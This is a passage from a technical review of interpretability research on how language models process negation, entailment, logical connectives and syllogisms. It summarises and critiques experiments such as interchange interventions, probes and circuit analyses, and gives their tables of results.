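Yoon and colleagues also found that models tend to repeat answers they were more confident about, although the strength and shape of this association vary between models. Let *m* be the original answer's lead over the alternative in the ordinary question, and let *s* be the amount by which negation shifts the comparison towards the alternative. The model repeats its original answer when *m* is greater than *s*. If *s* is 5, the model switches to the alternative when the lead was 3 but repeats itself when the lead was 8. Under an exclusion rule, a model that has identified the original answer must rank it below the others, however large its lead was. If anything, greater confidence should help, because the model can identify the answer to exclude more reliably.

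A model with an intact rule for negation might still show this association if it took odd questions about famous facts to be typing errors, since people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" But the model doesn't ignore the negation entirely when it fails. In head 13 of layer 31, attention to the answer-supplying words still fell from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent when the model went on to repeat its answer. For 150 questions, the model succeeded with some forms of negation and failed with others. This attention was again higher in the failures (16.2 per cent, compared with 8.5), so the model's response to the negation was weaker when it failed.

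The researchers then tried to strengthen it on 606 repeated answers.

| Model | Retrieval removed from five heads | Changes doubled in 256 neurons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 84.2 | 75.8 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 94.9 | 58.6 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 97.2 | 63.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7 | 60.0 | 54.3 |

The figures are the percentages of answers still repeated. The 606 cases are for Gemma 3-12B; the other models have between 473 and 604. Strengthening the neurons' response helps, but more than half of the failures remain in every model. Weakening retrieval has much less effect outside the smallest model, at least for the five heads selected.

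These heads also don't explain why confident answers survive negation. If stronger retrieval caused the failures, removing it when the model answers the ordinary question should lower the original answer's probability more in cases where the model later fails on the negated one. In Gemma 3-12B, removing it lowered the probability by about 8 per cent in successes and 5 per cent in failures, a difference within the margin of error. In Gemma 3-4B, retrieval by these heads was significantly weaker in failures. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link between stronger retrieval and repetition. The confidence must come mostly from other parts of the model, perhaps other heads or MLPs.

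Their training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), requires a larger correction when the model is more confident. It starts from the change in scores that negation already causes and multiplies it by a factor β:

target scores = ordinary scores + β × (negated scores − ordinary scores)

Suppose "Madrid" scores 12 and "Paris" 9 in the ordinary question, and 10 and 8.5 in the negated one, so "Madrid" still wins. ALiT multiplies these changes in score by β, the smallest value from 1 to 20 that puts some other answer ahead by the original lead of 3. Here β is 4, which gives "Madrid" 12 − 4 × 2 = 4 and "Paris" 9 − 4 × 0.5 = 7. With an original lead of 6 and the same changes, β would have to be 8. The model then learns to reproduce the target scores for negated questions, while a second loss term discourages changes to its ordinary answers.

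| Training of Gemma 3-12B | Answers changed, PopQA | Answers changed, other collections | Right category, PopQA | Diversity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 46.9 | 99.7 | 90.9 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 85.0 | 99.9 | 86.5 |
| Fine-tuning on alternatives | 96.8 | 86.5 | 100.0 | 8.0 |
| Penalising the original answer | 100.0 | 89.4 | 54.0 | 75.2 |
| Preferring an alternative to the original | 100.0 | 99.2 | 42.8 | 73.6 |

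Diversity is 100 minus the percentage of replies taken up by the most frequent answer in each group. ALiT is the only method that does well in all four columns, and it reduced average performance on four general tests only from 78.0 to 77.7 per cent. ALiT amplifies changes the model already makes, so its success suggests that those changes usually point in a useful direction. It doesn't show that the trained model excludes answers by rule. Yoon and colleagues report change rates after ALiT of 40.2 per cent when the original answer is the stock alternative and 67.1 per cent when it isn't. Neither figure fits the overall rates in the table, so the figures must come from a different evaluation or contain an error, but the two groups still differ.

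### Comparison with the construction account

Zhou and colleagues agree with the two studies of factual questions that "not" combines with other words in the prompt before it affects the last position. They also agree with Yoon and colleagues that later MLPs help select the answer. All three studies conclude that models register the negation even when they answer wrongly.

Their explanations of failure are similar. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to attention heads that promote the wrong answer, and Yoon and colleagues to a correction that is too weak, but in both cases *m* is greater than *s*. They disagree about how much attention matters. Zhou and colleagues raised Llama's accuracy by 17 percentage points by cutting off attention from layer 17 onwards, whereas Yoon and colleagues changed fewer than 3 per cent of Llama's repeated answers by removing retrieval from five heads. These figures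 are compatible, because the interventions differ greatly in size and Zhou and colleagues compared only the scores of two chosen words.

The accounts disagree more seriously about what the model promotes. On the construction account, what it promotes depends on what the prompt negates. For example, it promotes "solid" when the prompt says "not gas". Yoon and colleagues find that the model's preference depends mainly on the category and changes little with the original answer.

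The task probably explains much of this. An early layer can combine "gas" with "not" because both are in the prompt, and "gas" has a familiar contrary, so a model might construct "solid" from "not gas". For the capital of Spain, later layers have to retrieve "Madrid", which isn't in the prompt, and the shared shift has already formed by then. "Madrid" also has no contrary that a model could have learned in the same way, so the model might have nothing comparable to construct.

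Differences between models seem less important, though they affect the strength of the results. Both studies examined Llama 3.1-8B, one before instruction tuning and the other after. Removing the shared shift from the tuned version had its largest effect at layer 13, close to the layer-14 attention that Zhou and colleagues found essential, so the two methods may have found the same stage of processing in that model. But the candidate part of the activation closed 9 to 14 per cent of the gap in Llama, a much weaker effect than in Gemma, so the evidence for a stock preference is also weaker in Llama.

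Differences in method could explain some of the remaining disagreement. Zhou and colleagues' labelling would count "Paris" as evidence that the model constructs "not the capital of Spain", even if the model promotes "Paris" for every country. "Dog" could count as evidence for "not an amphibian" in the same way. Yoon and colleagues subtracted the ordinary question and compared different questions within a category, which can reveal whether the model favours the same answer across questions.

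Applying their comparison to Zhou and colleagues' prompts would help show whether the model represents each negated class or falls back on a default animal. "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not a mammal is a" should produce different changes at the last position if the model represents each class. If both changes favour "dog", the model is using a default, and its answer to the second prompt will be wrong because a dog is a mammal.

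## Negation in entailment between sentences

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Ann owns a poodle" entails "Ann owns a dog", because every poodle is a dog. Negating both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. "Ann does not own a dog" entails "Ann does not own a poodle", but not vice versa, since she might own a beagle. The rules for "not" explain the reversal. If Ann doesn't own a dog, then her owning a poodle would lead to a contradiction, because she would also own a dog, so she doesn't own a poodle.

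The answer in this entailment task depends only on how two words are related and whether a negation applies to them, not on whether either sentence is true. The model therefore doesn't have to recall a fact, as it would to answer a question about the capital of Spain. This makes it possible to state and test a simple hypothesis about what the network computes.

### An algorithm with two variables

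Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, wrote the hypothesis as a short algorithm for pairs of sentences that differ in one word:

1. Find the relation between the two words. Call it "forward" if the first sentence has the more specific word, and "reverse" if it has the more general one.
2. Check whether the sentences contain "not".
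3. If they do, swap "forward" and "reverse". If they don't, leave the value alone.

The first sentence entails the second if the final value is "forward".

| First sentence | Second sentence | Word relation | "Not"? | Final value | Entailment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann owns a poodle | Ann owns a dog | forward | no | forward | yes |
| Ann owns a dog | Ann owns a poodle | reverse | no | reverse | no |
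| Ann does not own a dog | Ann does not own a poodle | reverse | yes | forward | yes |
| Ann does not own a poodle | Ann does not own a dog | forward | yes | reverse | no |

The final value is "forward" when either the first sentence has the more specific word or the sentences contain "not", but not both. This is another exclusive-or, so the formula with one ReLU would compute it if the word relation replaced the claim's truth value.

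The second step only checks whether "not" is present and does not account for its scope. "The man who did not smile owns a poodle" entails "The man who did not smile owns a dog", but the algorithm would reverse the relation and give the wrong answer.

### BERT before and after training on negated pairs

Geiger, Richardson and Potts built a dataset called MoNLI (Monotonicity Natural Language Inference) to match the algorithm. They took sentences from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, and replaced one noun in each with a more general or more specific noun. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" became "The three children are not holding flowers". The original and altered sentences gave two test items, one in each order, and exactly one of the two was an entailment. Of the 2,678 items, 1,202 have a "not" that governs the replaced word and 1,476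 have no negation affecting it.

The researchers trained several networks on SNLI alone, then trained them further on negated MoNLI pairs. ESIM is an older network designed for entailment, and CBOW treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing on MoNLI would give 50%.

| Model | SNLI, before | Affirmative pairs, before | Negated pairs, before | SNLI, after | Negated pairs, after |
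|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| CBOW | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |

BERT's accuracy of 2.2 per cent on the negated pairs is what we would expect if it used the word relations correctly but took no account of "not", since it would then get nearly every pair wrong. It could learn little about negation from SNLI, where only 38 examples have a negation in both sentences. Adding a second collection with about 18,000 such examples hardly changed the results, though few of those examples may have involved this kind of inference.

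For the further training, the researchers used 1,002 negated pairs and held out 200 whose replaced words did not occur among them. BERT therefore could not have scored 90.0 per cent on the held-out pairs by memorising which negated word pairs are entailments. But the test is narrow, because the held-out pairs cover only six nouns and 88 of the 200 involve "dog".

A more serious weakness is that all the additional training pairs were negated. A model could pass the test by learning to reverse every word relation, whether or not the sentences contained "not". CBOW's high score shows that the test requires little knowledge of sentence structure. The steep falls in CBOW's and ESIM's accuracy on SNLI suggest that the additional training made them worse at affirmative sentences. BERT's accuracy on SNLI barely changed, which is indirect evidence that it reverses the relation only after "not". Its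 accuracy on affirmative MoNLI pairs after the additional training would have been better evidence, but the researchers did not report it.

### Swapping the word relation

Geiger and colleagues then searched the retrained BERT for the algorithm's first variable, the word relation. They considered 36 vectors per example, one at each of the 12 layers for each of three tokens: the two words that differ and [CLS], a special token that BERT's classifier uses to predict the answer.

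Probes could read the word relation from all of these vectors except those at [CLS] in the first two layers, and the final answer from all except those at [CLS] in the first four. At [CLS] in layers 3 and 4, they could therefore read the relation but not yet the answer, as we would expect from the algorithm. In later layers of [CLS] and at the other positions, they could read both, so they did little to show where the network combines the relation with "not".

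To test whether BERT uses the word relation, the researchers ran interchange interventions and compared each new answer with the algorithm's. Suppose the base pair contains "not" and changes "trees" to "elms", so the first sentence entails the second. The researchers replace a vector from this pair with the corresponding vector from a pair that changes "pugs" to "dogs". If that vector holds the word relation, the relation changes from "reverse" to "forward", the "not" reverses it, and the answer should change to "no entailment".

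After trial runs at all 36 locations, the researchers chose the layer 3 vector at the replaced word in the second sentence. They made about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples in MoNLI. They searched for subsets in which every swap between two members gave the answer the algorithm predicts. The largest had 98 examples, and three others had 63, 47 and 37. If the swaps had affected the answers at random, the expected number of subsets larger than 20 would have been below one in 100 million.

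The word "partially" in the paper's title refers to this result. The four subsets contain 245 examples, about 9 per cent of MoNLI, and within each of them BERT behaves as if the vector held the word relation. The 9 per cent figure does not estimate how often the algorithm predicts BERT's behaviour, because a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same subset. If one in ten pairs of examples failed at random, we would expect the largest subset without a failure to contain only about 85 examples. The share of all 7 million swaps that succeeded would be easier to interpret, but the paper reports only the subsets. Geiger and colleagues also note that they searched one location exhaustively, that BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs, and that their search method could have missed larger subsets.

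However, the failures were probably not random. The largest subset involves only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in MoNLI, and the researchers describe it as a coherent semantic space. This pattern is closer to an operation limited to certain concepts than to a general one.

These swaps also test negation only indirectly, since they replace the word relation and leave "not" in place. Each subset had to include both word relations but did not have to include both negated and affirmative sentences. If a subset contained only negated pairs, the results would be equally consistent with a network that checked for "not" and one that always reversed the relation.

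### A separate variable for negation

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a test that treated negation as a separate variable. The researchers again trained a BERT model on MoNLI until it answered perfectly, then used distributed alignment search to find one part of the [CLS] vector for the word relation and another for the presence of "not".

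Replacing the second part with the corresponding part from an affirmative pair is an informative test of negation because the effect should depend on the words. For "Ann does not own a dog" followed by "Ann does not own a poodle", the replacement should change the answer from "yes" to "no". With the sentences in the other order, it should change the answer from "no" to "yes". A vector that held only the answer "no" could not have both effects.

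At layer 9, with 256 of the 768 rotated dimensions for each variable, every swap gave the predicted answer. With the same number of dimensions, accuracy was 67 per cent at layer 7 and 86 per cent at layer 11. Alignments based on groups of individual neurons, without a rotation, reached at most 60 per cent. The mapping is linear, so the proof by Sutter and colleagues that any algorithm can match any network does not apply to it directly. However, the perfect score is the best of three runs, and the researchers measured it on the data they had used to find the rotation, so it doesn't show that the same directions would work for new words.

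The first variable turned out to encode the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. The researchers could split its part of the vector into two smaller parts, one for each word, and swapping a single word's identity had the predicted effect 98 per cent of the time. At layer 9, the network evidently still represents "poodle" and "dog" separately and has not reduced them to the relation "forward". Later layers may compute the relation from the two words by a general rule, or they may draw on a stored list of word pairs.

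The evidence for the second variable is more direct than a probe's accuracy or the effect of switching off a component. Within MoNLI, the network has a state that works like "not" in the algorithm, reversing an entailment in either direction. But the researchers trained the network on a task where this reversal was the only thing to learn about "not", and each pair of sentences differs in a single word. The experiment shows that training can produce such a variable in a transformer, but not that a model acquires one from ordinary text or that the variable would respond correctly when "not" governs something else.

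*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) had already tested longer sentences, such as "every silly professor sells not every book". The algorithm for these sentences uses a tree of variables. Each variable holds the relation between a pair of matching phrases, and the algorithm combines them step by step to find the relation between the whole sentences. BERT answered 88 per cent of a difficult test set correctly and partly matched the tree under interchange interventions. An older recurrent network answered 46 per cent correctly and showed no such structure. Here too, training helped create the structure the researchers were looking for, because the training data included the correct relation for every pair of matching phrases as well as for whole sentences.

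### When entailment models ignore the context

Models that score well on general entailment tests may not make this distinction at all. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, changed the sentences instead of the activations. They replaced the algorithm's check for "not" with a check for monotonicity, a more general property of the context. A context is downward monotone if it reverses entailments, as "does not own a ..." does, and upward monotone if it preserves them. "You can't live without fruit" does not entail "You can't live without strawberries", because "can't" and "without" each reverse entailments and so cancel out. The algorithm would get this pair wrong because it only checks for negation.

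The researchers measured how often each of eight models changed its answer when it should have and when it shouldn't have. One was RoBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI, a standard entailment dataset on which it scored 94 per cent. When they replaced the two words, its answer changed in 61 per cent of cases where it should have and 34 per cent of cases where it shouldn't have. When they replaced the context, its answer changed about as often when it should have as when it shouldn't have. Its answers therefore depended largely on the words and little on whether the context reversed the entailment. Training on HELP, a dataset built for this kind of inference, made the model much more sensitive to the context but reduced its MultiNLI score to 67 per cent.

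It is harder to establish how such models use monotonicity internally. In an earlier study, *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) trained probes on the final [CLS] vector and removed the directions the probes had used. In the HELP-trained RoBERTa, a monotonicity probe's accuracy fell from 88 to 41 per cent, but the model's entailment accuracy fell by only 0.09 points. Removing both monotonicity and the word relation had no harmful effect either.

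Removing the probes' directions does not show whether the model used monotonicity or the word relation, because the method evidently leaves enough redundant information behind for the classifier to work. Removing the directions for the entailment answer itself lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, even though the classifier must get that answer from the vector somehow. The model could also have combined the two variables by the last layer and no longer need them separately. When the researchers instead kept only the probes' directions, those for the answer and the word relation restored accuracy quickly, but those for monotonicity were not much faster than random directions. This test was therefore inconclusive for monotonicity, the variable that matters most for negation.

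### Generative models without special training

BERT and RoBERTa are older models, and in all these experiments researchers had trained them to classify entailments. Doan and colleagues tested a similar structure in 2026 in two generative models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, without changing the models' weights. They replaced the word relation with a simpler variable, whether a statement and a claim describe the same event. The hypothesis is

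verdict = *m* · *p*ₛ · *p*꜀

where *m* is 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't, and the polarities *p*ₛ (statement) and *p*꜀ (claim) are +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. A verdict of +1 means true, −1 false and 0 undetermined. If the statement is "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim is "John visited PlaceA", the verdict is 1 · (−1) · 1 = −1, or false.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a 64-dimensional subspace of the activation for each variable, and tested it on held-out events. Several controls distinguished a variable from the answer it leads to. In one, the source's statement and claim both had the opposite polarity to the base's, so the source and base had the same answer. Copying only the claim's polarity from the source should still reverse the base's answer. The table gives each variable's lowest accuracy on any control, in per cent.

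| Variable | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, before answer | Qwen3-8B, before answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement's polarity | 68.3 | 70.2 | 41.7 | 15.3 |
| Claim's polarity | 77.0 | 88.1 | 52.4 | 13.3 |
| Whether the polarities agree | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Whether the events match | 88.4 | 90.7 | 68.9 | 62.9 |

The models seem to hold the two polarities near the end of the claim, compare them, and carry only the result to the answer. The near-perfect scores for agreement are weaker evidence than they look, because when the events match, the polarities agree exactly when the claim is true, so this part of the activation may just hold the verdict. It also behaved differently when it came from a source whose events did not match. In Qwen3-8B, inserting it at the end of the claim then left the answer unchanged in only 11 per cent of cases, even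 though the agreement value stayed the same. The results for the claim's polarity are better evidence of a variable for negation, because the controls rule out the verdict as an explanation.

The part for agreement, which the researchers had found using only "did not", worked almost perfectly with "never" and with "failed to", which contains no negation word. The part for the claim's polarity transferred less well. With "failed to", its accuracy at the end of the claim was 66.9 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 59.9 in Phi-4 Mini.

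This experiment avoids the main weakness of the work on BERT, because nobody had trained these two models specifically for the task. But a statement and a claim count as matching only if they have the same subject, verb and object, so the hypothesis doesn't cover the inference from "dog" to "poodle". It also fails for quantified subjects, since "No one visited PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but the formula returns "undetermined". Yanaka and Yamamoto propose extending their work on function vectors to inferences that depend on monotonicity, but have not yet done so.

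An experiment on "dog" and "poodle" in a generative model would also have to account for models representing one direction of the word relation better than the other. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found this imbalance by testing word pairs in both orders, such as "animal" with "dog" and "dog" with "animal". The algorithm needs both directions because "not" turns each into the other. A model that represents one direction poorly would make mistakes on some negated pairs even if it handled "not" perfectly, so an experimenter would first have to check its answers to the same pairs without "not".

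## And, or and if

"And", "or" and "if" each join two claims, unlike "not", which changes a single claim. A network that followed the truth table for "and" would need the truth values of both parts and a way to combine them. Researchers studying "and" and "or" have mostly tested whether the truth value of the whole statement can be read from a model's activations. For "if", they have instead traced how a model gets from stated rules and facts to a conclusion, because "if" is mainly used to infer something new from something known.

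### Truth directions for compound statements

Bürger and colleagues built compound statements from their six topics to test whether the general truth direction, t_G, would still separate true from false. Their conjunctions use the template "It is the case both that ... and that ...", with the two statements chosen so that the conjunction is true half the time. A direction learned from simple affirmative and negated statements did separate true compounds from false ones, and did so better than a direction learned from affirmative statements alone. Adding compounds to the training data helped only marginally.

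They also used principal component analysis to count the main directions along which true and false statements differ. Affirmative and negated statements alone had given two directions, and adding conjunctions and disjunctions produced no significant third. But before the analysis, they averaged all the false statements in each dataset. This merges conjunctions in which only the first half is false with those in which only the second half is, so a representation of the separate parts could easily disappear from the result.

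Bürger and colleagues also removed t_G and t_P from the activations and trained a new direction on what remained. When they trained it only on simple statements about cities, it failed on other topics, but when they added conjunctions to the training data, it worked on conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics. Compound statements therefore share some truth-related information outside the two main directions, though it is a small part of the total and the researchers do not identify it.

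Bao and colleagues trained their four kinds of probe on simple statements and tested them on the same compounds in Llama-3.1-8B. All the probes scored above the study's pass mark, an AUROC of 0.5. But they did notably worse on disjunctions than on conjunctions when the statements were about animals, chemical symbols or Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions may be harder for the model to interpret.

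But the two datasets differ in more than the connecting word. In five of the six topics, a disjunction offers two alternatives for a single item, such as Azerbaijan or Russia for the location of the city of Korla. The halves are never both true, so these statements don't include the only case where inclusive and exclusive "or" differ. Every true disjunction in these topics therefore has a false half, unlike a true conjunction. The weaker transfer could come from mixing true and false claims rather than from the word "or".

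Poulis and colleagues probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found that probes for single facts and for conjunctions of two facts about cities became almost perfect in the early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic and for counting statements about five cities became accurate much later. Probes for "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France" became accurate as early as those for conjunctions when only two cities followed. With two cities, the statement is logically a conjunction, and Poulis and colleagues call this a shortcut because the model can check the two facts without counting.

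### Why a readable truth value is not enough

None of these results shows that the network computed the truth of a whole statement from the truth of its parts, because the probe could have computed it instead. This is a bigger problem for "and" and "or" than for negation. A linear probe can compute "and" or "or" by adding two separate truth values, but it can't compute the truth of a negated statement from the claim's truth value and the presence of "not".

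| First half | Second half | Number of true halves | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 2 | true | true |
| true | false | 1 | false | true |
| false | true | 1 | false | true |
| false | false | 0 | false | false |

A conjunction is true only if both halves are true, and a disjunction is true if at least one half is. Within each kind, true compounds therefore always have more true halves than false ones. Researchers calculate the AUROC separately for each kind, so a probe that only counted true halves would score a perfect 1 on both, without any information about whether "and" or "or" joined them. Such a count might also be the extra structure that Bürger and colleagues found, since it would carry over from conjunctions to disjunctions as their new direction did.

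A probe could pass even if it detected only whether the last half of a statement was true. It would score about 0.79 on conjunctions, given how Bürger and colleagues sampled them, and 0.75 on disjunctions from the five topics. Both scores are well above the pass mark that Bao and colleagues used.

Counting would also explain the order in which Poulis and colleagues' tasks became readable. A conjunction is true when the number of true parts is high enough, so a linear probe can find it as soon as the separate facts are present. "Exactly 2 of 5" is false when the number is either too low or too high. If the false statements include both kinds of error, no single cut-off on a simple sum separates them from the true ones, and the network has to compute something further before a linear probe can succeed.

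A better control would keep the two claims fixed and change only the connective. "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" is false, while the same sentence with "or" is true, although both contain one true claim and one false one. A probe trained only on simple statements should score the "or" sentence higher if the network has computed the truth of the whole sentence, and should score both the same if the network has only counted the true claims.

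An intervention would be more decisive. Suppose an experimenter finds the part of the activations that holds the truth value of the first half of a statement and changes it from false to true. Whether the truth value of the whole statement should also change depends on the second half.

| Second half | Whole statement with "and" | Whole statement with "or" |
|---|---|---|
| true | changes from false to true | stays true |
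| false | stays false | changes from false to true |

If the network only stores the two values side by side, the change should raise a probe's score by the same amount in all four cases. If it combines them, the score and the model's answer should change in two cases and stay the same in the other two. Causal abstraction requires this kind of test, called an interchange intervention, and a probe's accuracy can't substitute for it.

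### Finding the premises

Hong and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied how models solve short logic puzzles that combine "if" with "and" or "or". The letters are chosen at random, so a model can't rely on facts it has memorised. One puzzle of this kind is:

- Rules: F or G implies H. J implies K.
- Facts: F is true. G is false. J is true.
- Question: what is the truth value of H?

F gives "F or G" by the introduction rule for "or". "F or G" and the puzzle's first rule then give H by the elimination rule for "if". The facts about G and J are not needed. The prompt includes a few solved puzzles, which teach the model to write a minimal proof: "F is true. F or G implies H; H True."

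The experiments concern the first letter of that proof. To write "F", the model has to identify which rule the question is about and which fact satisfies it, before it has written any steps down. Whenever the models got an "or" puzzle wrong, their first letter was wrong. On these puzzles, Mistral-7B produced a correct proof about 70 per cent of the time and Gemma-2-9B about 83 per cent. Gemma-2-27B also solved puzzles with "and", and scored 86 per cent on the full set.

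Hong and colleagues paired each prompt with one that asked about K instead of H, so that the proof should begin with "J" instead of "F". They patched the output of individual attention heads from one run into the other and measured the change in the logit difference between the two letters. In Gemma-2-9B, 13 heads stood out, and they sorted these into four groups by what the heads attend to. The last column describes one head from each group, counting only its attention to the current puzzle.

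| Role | Heads | Where the head writes | Where one such head attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the rule | 4 | the "H" in the question | over 85% on the "H" that ends the first rule |
| Move that information | 3 | the colon after "Answer" | about 50% on the "H" in the question |
| Find the fact | 4 | the same colon | about 60% on "F is true" |
| Choose the letter | 2 | the same colon | about 80% on "F" |

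The groups roughly follow the order of the layers, from 19 to 30. The network appears to work backwards from the question to the rule, and then from the rule to the fact.

To test these roles, the researchers intervened on parts of the heads. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a vector from the position it writes to, called the query, with a vector from each position it can read, called the key. It copies a third vector, called the value. For the heads that locate the rule, changing the query had a large effect, so where they attend depends on which letter the question contains. For the heads that move information, only changing the value mattered. They attend to the same place whatever the question is and pass on the information there.

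In another test, Hong and colleagues swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't affect the answer. They then took the attention keys at the rules from the swapped prompt and inserted them into the original run. A head that looks up the right rule should now attend to the wrong one, because the right rule's key is at the other rule's position. The effects were largest for the heads that locate the rule.

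A third test reversed the facts, making F false and G true, so that the proof should begin with "G". In Mistral-7B, inserting the new keys at the facts affected the answer mainly through one set of heads within the group that finds the fact. Doing the same for the heads that choose the letter had little effect, but changing their queries did affect the answer. The truth values therefore seem to reach these heads indirectly, through information that earlier heads have moved to the end of the prompt.

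The researchers then checked whether the selected heads are sufficient. They ran the model on the question about H, but from the question onwards, they replaced the output of every unselected head with its output for the question about K. In the table, 1 means the model favors the right letter as strongly as usual, and −1 means it favors the other question's letter equally strongly.

| Heads allowed to respond to the right question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
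|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| All four groups | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except those that locate the rule | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except those that move information | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except those that find the fact | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except those that choose the letter | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The selected heads almost fully restore the normal preference, and every group is needed. The MLPs were never held fixed, so they may contribute to the computation between the heads, although patching any single MLP other than the first layer's had little effect.

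### What the circuit leaves open

This is much better evidence for a step-by-step procedure than any probe has provided for "and" or "or", but it is less clear that the procedure depends on the meaning of "implies". Before the question, the letter H appears only once in the puzzle, at the end of the rule the model needs, so a head could find that rule by looking for an earlier H. Adding a rule such as "H implies M" would test this, because H would then appear in two rules and only one of them could prove H. Applying the elimination rule for "if" requires telling a rule's condition from its conclusion.

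The experiments also don't cover how the model draws the conclusion. They explain how it chooses "F" as the fact to cite, but "H True" comes later, when the relevant fact and rule are already in the text. Hong and colleagues found that when Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B write out the rule, they reuse the heads that locate the rule and choose the letter, but this still concerns retrieving a premise rather than working out what follows from it.

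Hong and colleagues call the models' reasoning lazy, meaning that the models do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question. Comparing the two questions can't establish this, because the prompts are identical up to the letter in the question. Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the activations before that letter are identical too. The comparison therefore can't show whether a model had already computed that H is true while processing the facts.

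The most relevant experiment for "and" and "or" used Gemma-2-27B. The researchers changed "F or G implies H" to "F and G implies H" but kept the facts the same, with one of F and G true and the other false. The proof should now begin with the false fact, because it prevents the rule from applying and leaves H undetermined. Two heads in layer 23 attend to the word "and" or "or" in the relevant rule, and patching them between the two versions strongly affected which letter the model chose. The researchers found no comparable heads with a strong effect in the 9B model, which they had tested only on "or".

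This test changes only the connecting word, a control missing from the truth-direction studies. It shows that the word affects what the model does with the same two truth values. But the model could pass by just looking for a true fact to cite for "or" and a false one for "and". That works whenever exactly one part is true, the only case tested. It would fail for "and" when both parts are true, because the proof then has to cite both.

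### A small transformer trained on the puzzle

Hong and colleagues found something very similar to this search instruction in a transformer they trained from scratch, which has three layers with three attention heads each and no MLPs. Its puzzles have longer chains, such as "M implies N. P implies Q. N or Q implies R", alongside a separate chain without "and" or "or". The model solved every test puzzle.

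When the question is about the chain with "or", the proof should begin with a true starting letter, for example "M" if M is true and P is false. After two layers, a linear classifier trained to predict the first letter from the final position always predicted a true letter if the puzzle had "or" and a false one if it had "and". At this stage, the network had used the connecting word to select a truth value but had not identified the right letter. Two heads in the third layer supply the two starting letters of the relevant chain, here M and P. The right answer is a starting letter that also has the selected truth value.

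To check that the third layer uses the information from the second, the researchers swapped the second layer's state at the final position between the "and" and "or" versions of the same puzzle. Accuracy fell from 100 to about 71 per cent. If the third layer got the connecting word only from this state, accuracy should have fallen to about 50 per cent, because the word changes the correct first letter only when exactly one starting letter is true, which should be about half the time. Some information about the word probably reaches the answer by another route.

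The network also uses a signal that records which of the two chains the question is about. When the researchers subtracted this signal from puzzles about the simple chain, the model consistently gave the correct first letter for the other chain. Adding it to puzzles about the chain with "and" or "or" made the third layer read from where it normally gets the simple chain's answer, but the model did not give that answer on more than 90 per cent of puzzles. Classifiers trained to read the answer from the activations were right at most 32.7 per cent of the time, which suggests the network hadn't computed it.

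### Syllogisms and the repeated term

"All A are B" is also a kind of conditional, since it means that if something is an A, it is a B. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how models chain two such statements. They gave the model the prompt "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and measured the logit of "C" minus the logit of "B". They looked for the circuit that completes this argument in GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 345 million parameters, and used random letters so that the model could rely only on the argument's form.

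The early layers favour the wrong answer, "B", because the model tends to repeat what followed "All A are" the first time. Several heads then detect at the second "B" that this letter has occurred before. At "C" in the second premise, head 10 in layer 11 attends most to that second "B". The logit lens shows that this head lowers the score of whatever letter it attends to, much like the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small. Later heads carry the result to the end of the prompt, where "C" then scores higher than "B".

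The model therefore gets the answer by suppressing the term that the premises share. This produces the right conclusion, but it may not depend on the argument being valid. To find the circuit, Kim and colleagues replaced the second "B" with a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C". That change both removes the repetition and makes the argument invalid, so it can't show which of the two the heads respond to. The prompt "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are" would separate them, because "B" still repeats but "C" no longer follows. Of the two letters, only "B" is a correct completion, but a mechanism that merely suppresses repeated terms would favour "C".

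The circuit was necessary and sufficient for every valid form of syllogism on which the model was at least 60 per cent accurate. Kim and colleagues also found similar patterns of suppression in Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. The circuit was still necessary when they replaced the letters with words. Some of these arguments had true premises, such as "All men are humans", and others had false ones, such as "All people are blond". Validity does not depend on whether the premises are true, so the model should complete both kinds equally well.

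But with real words, additional heads that encode common-sense knowledge also affected the result, and the heads' contributions became more complicated in larger models. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models have learned reasoning mechanisms that transfer between contents, but not abstract logical primitives. Interference from the common-sense heads doesn't by itself justify the claim that the models lack such primitives. A network could apply a rule correctly in one set of heads while others push the answer towards what is familiar, as Zhou and colleagues proposed for negation. If switching off the common-sense heads restored the valid answer for false premises, that would suggest that the reasoning mechanism is intact and those heads compete with it. The doubt about repetition is a better reason not to call the mechanism a rule.

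### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

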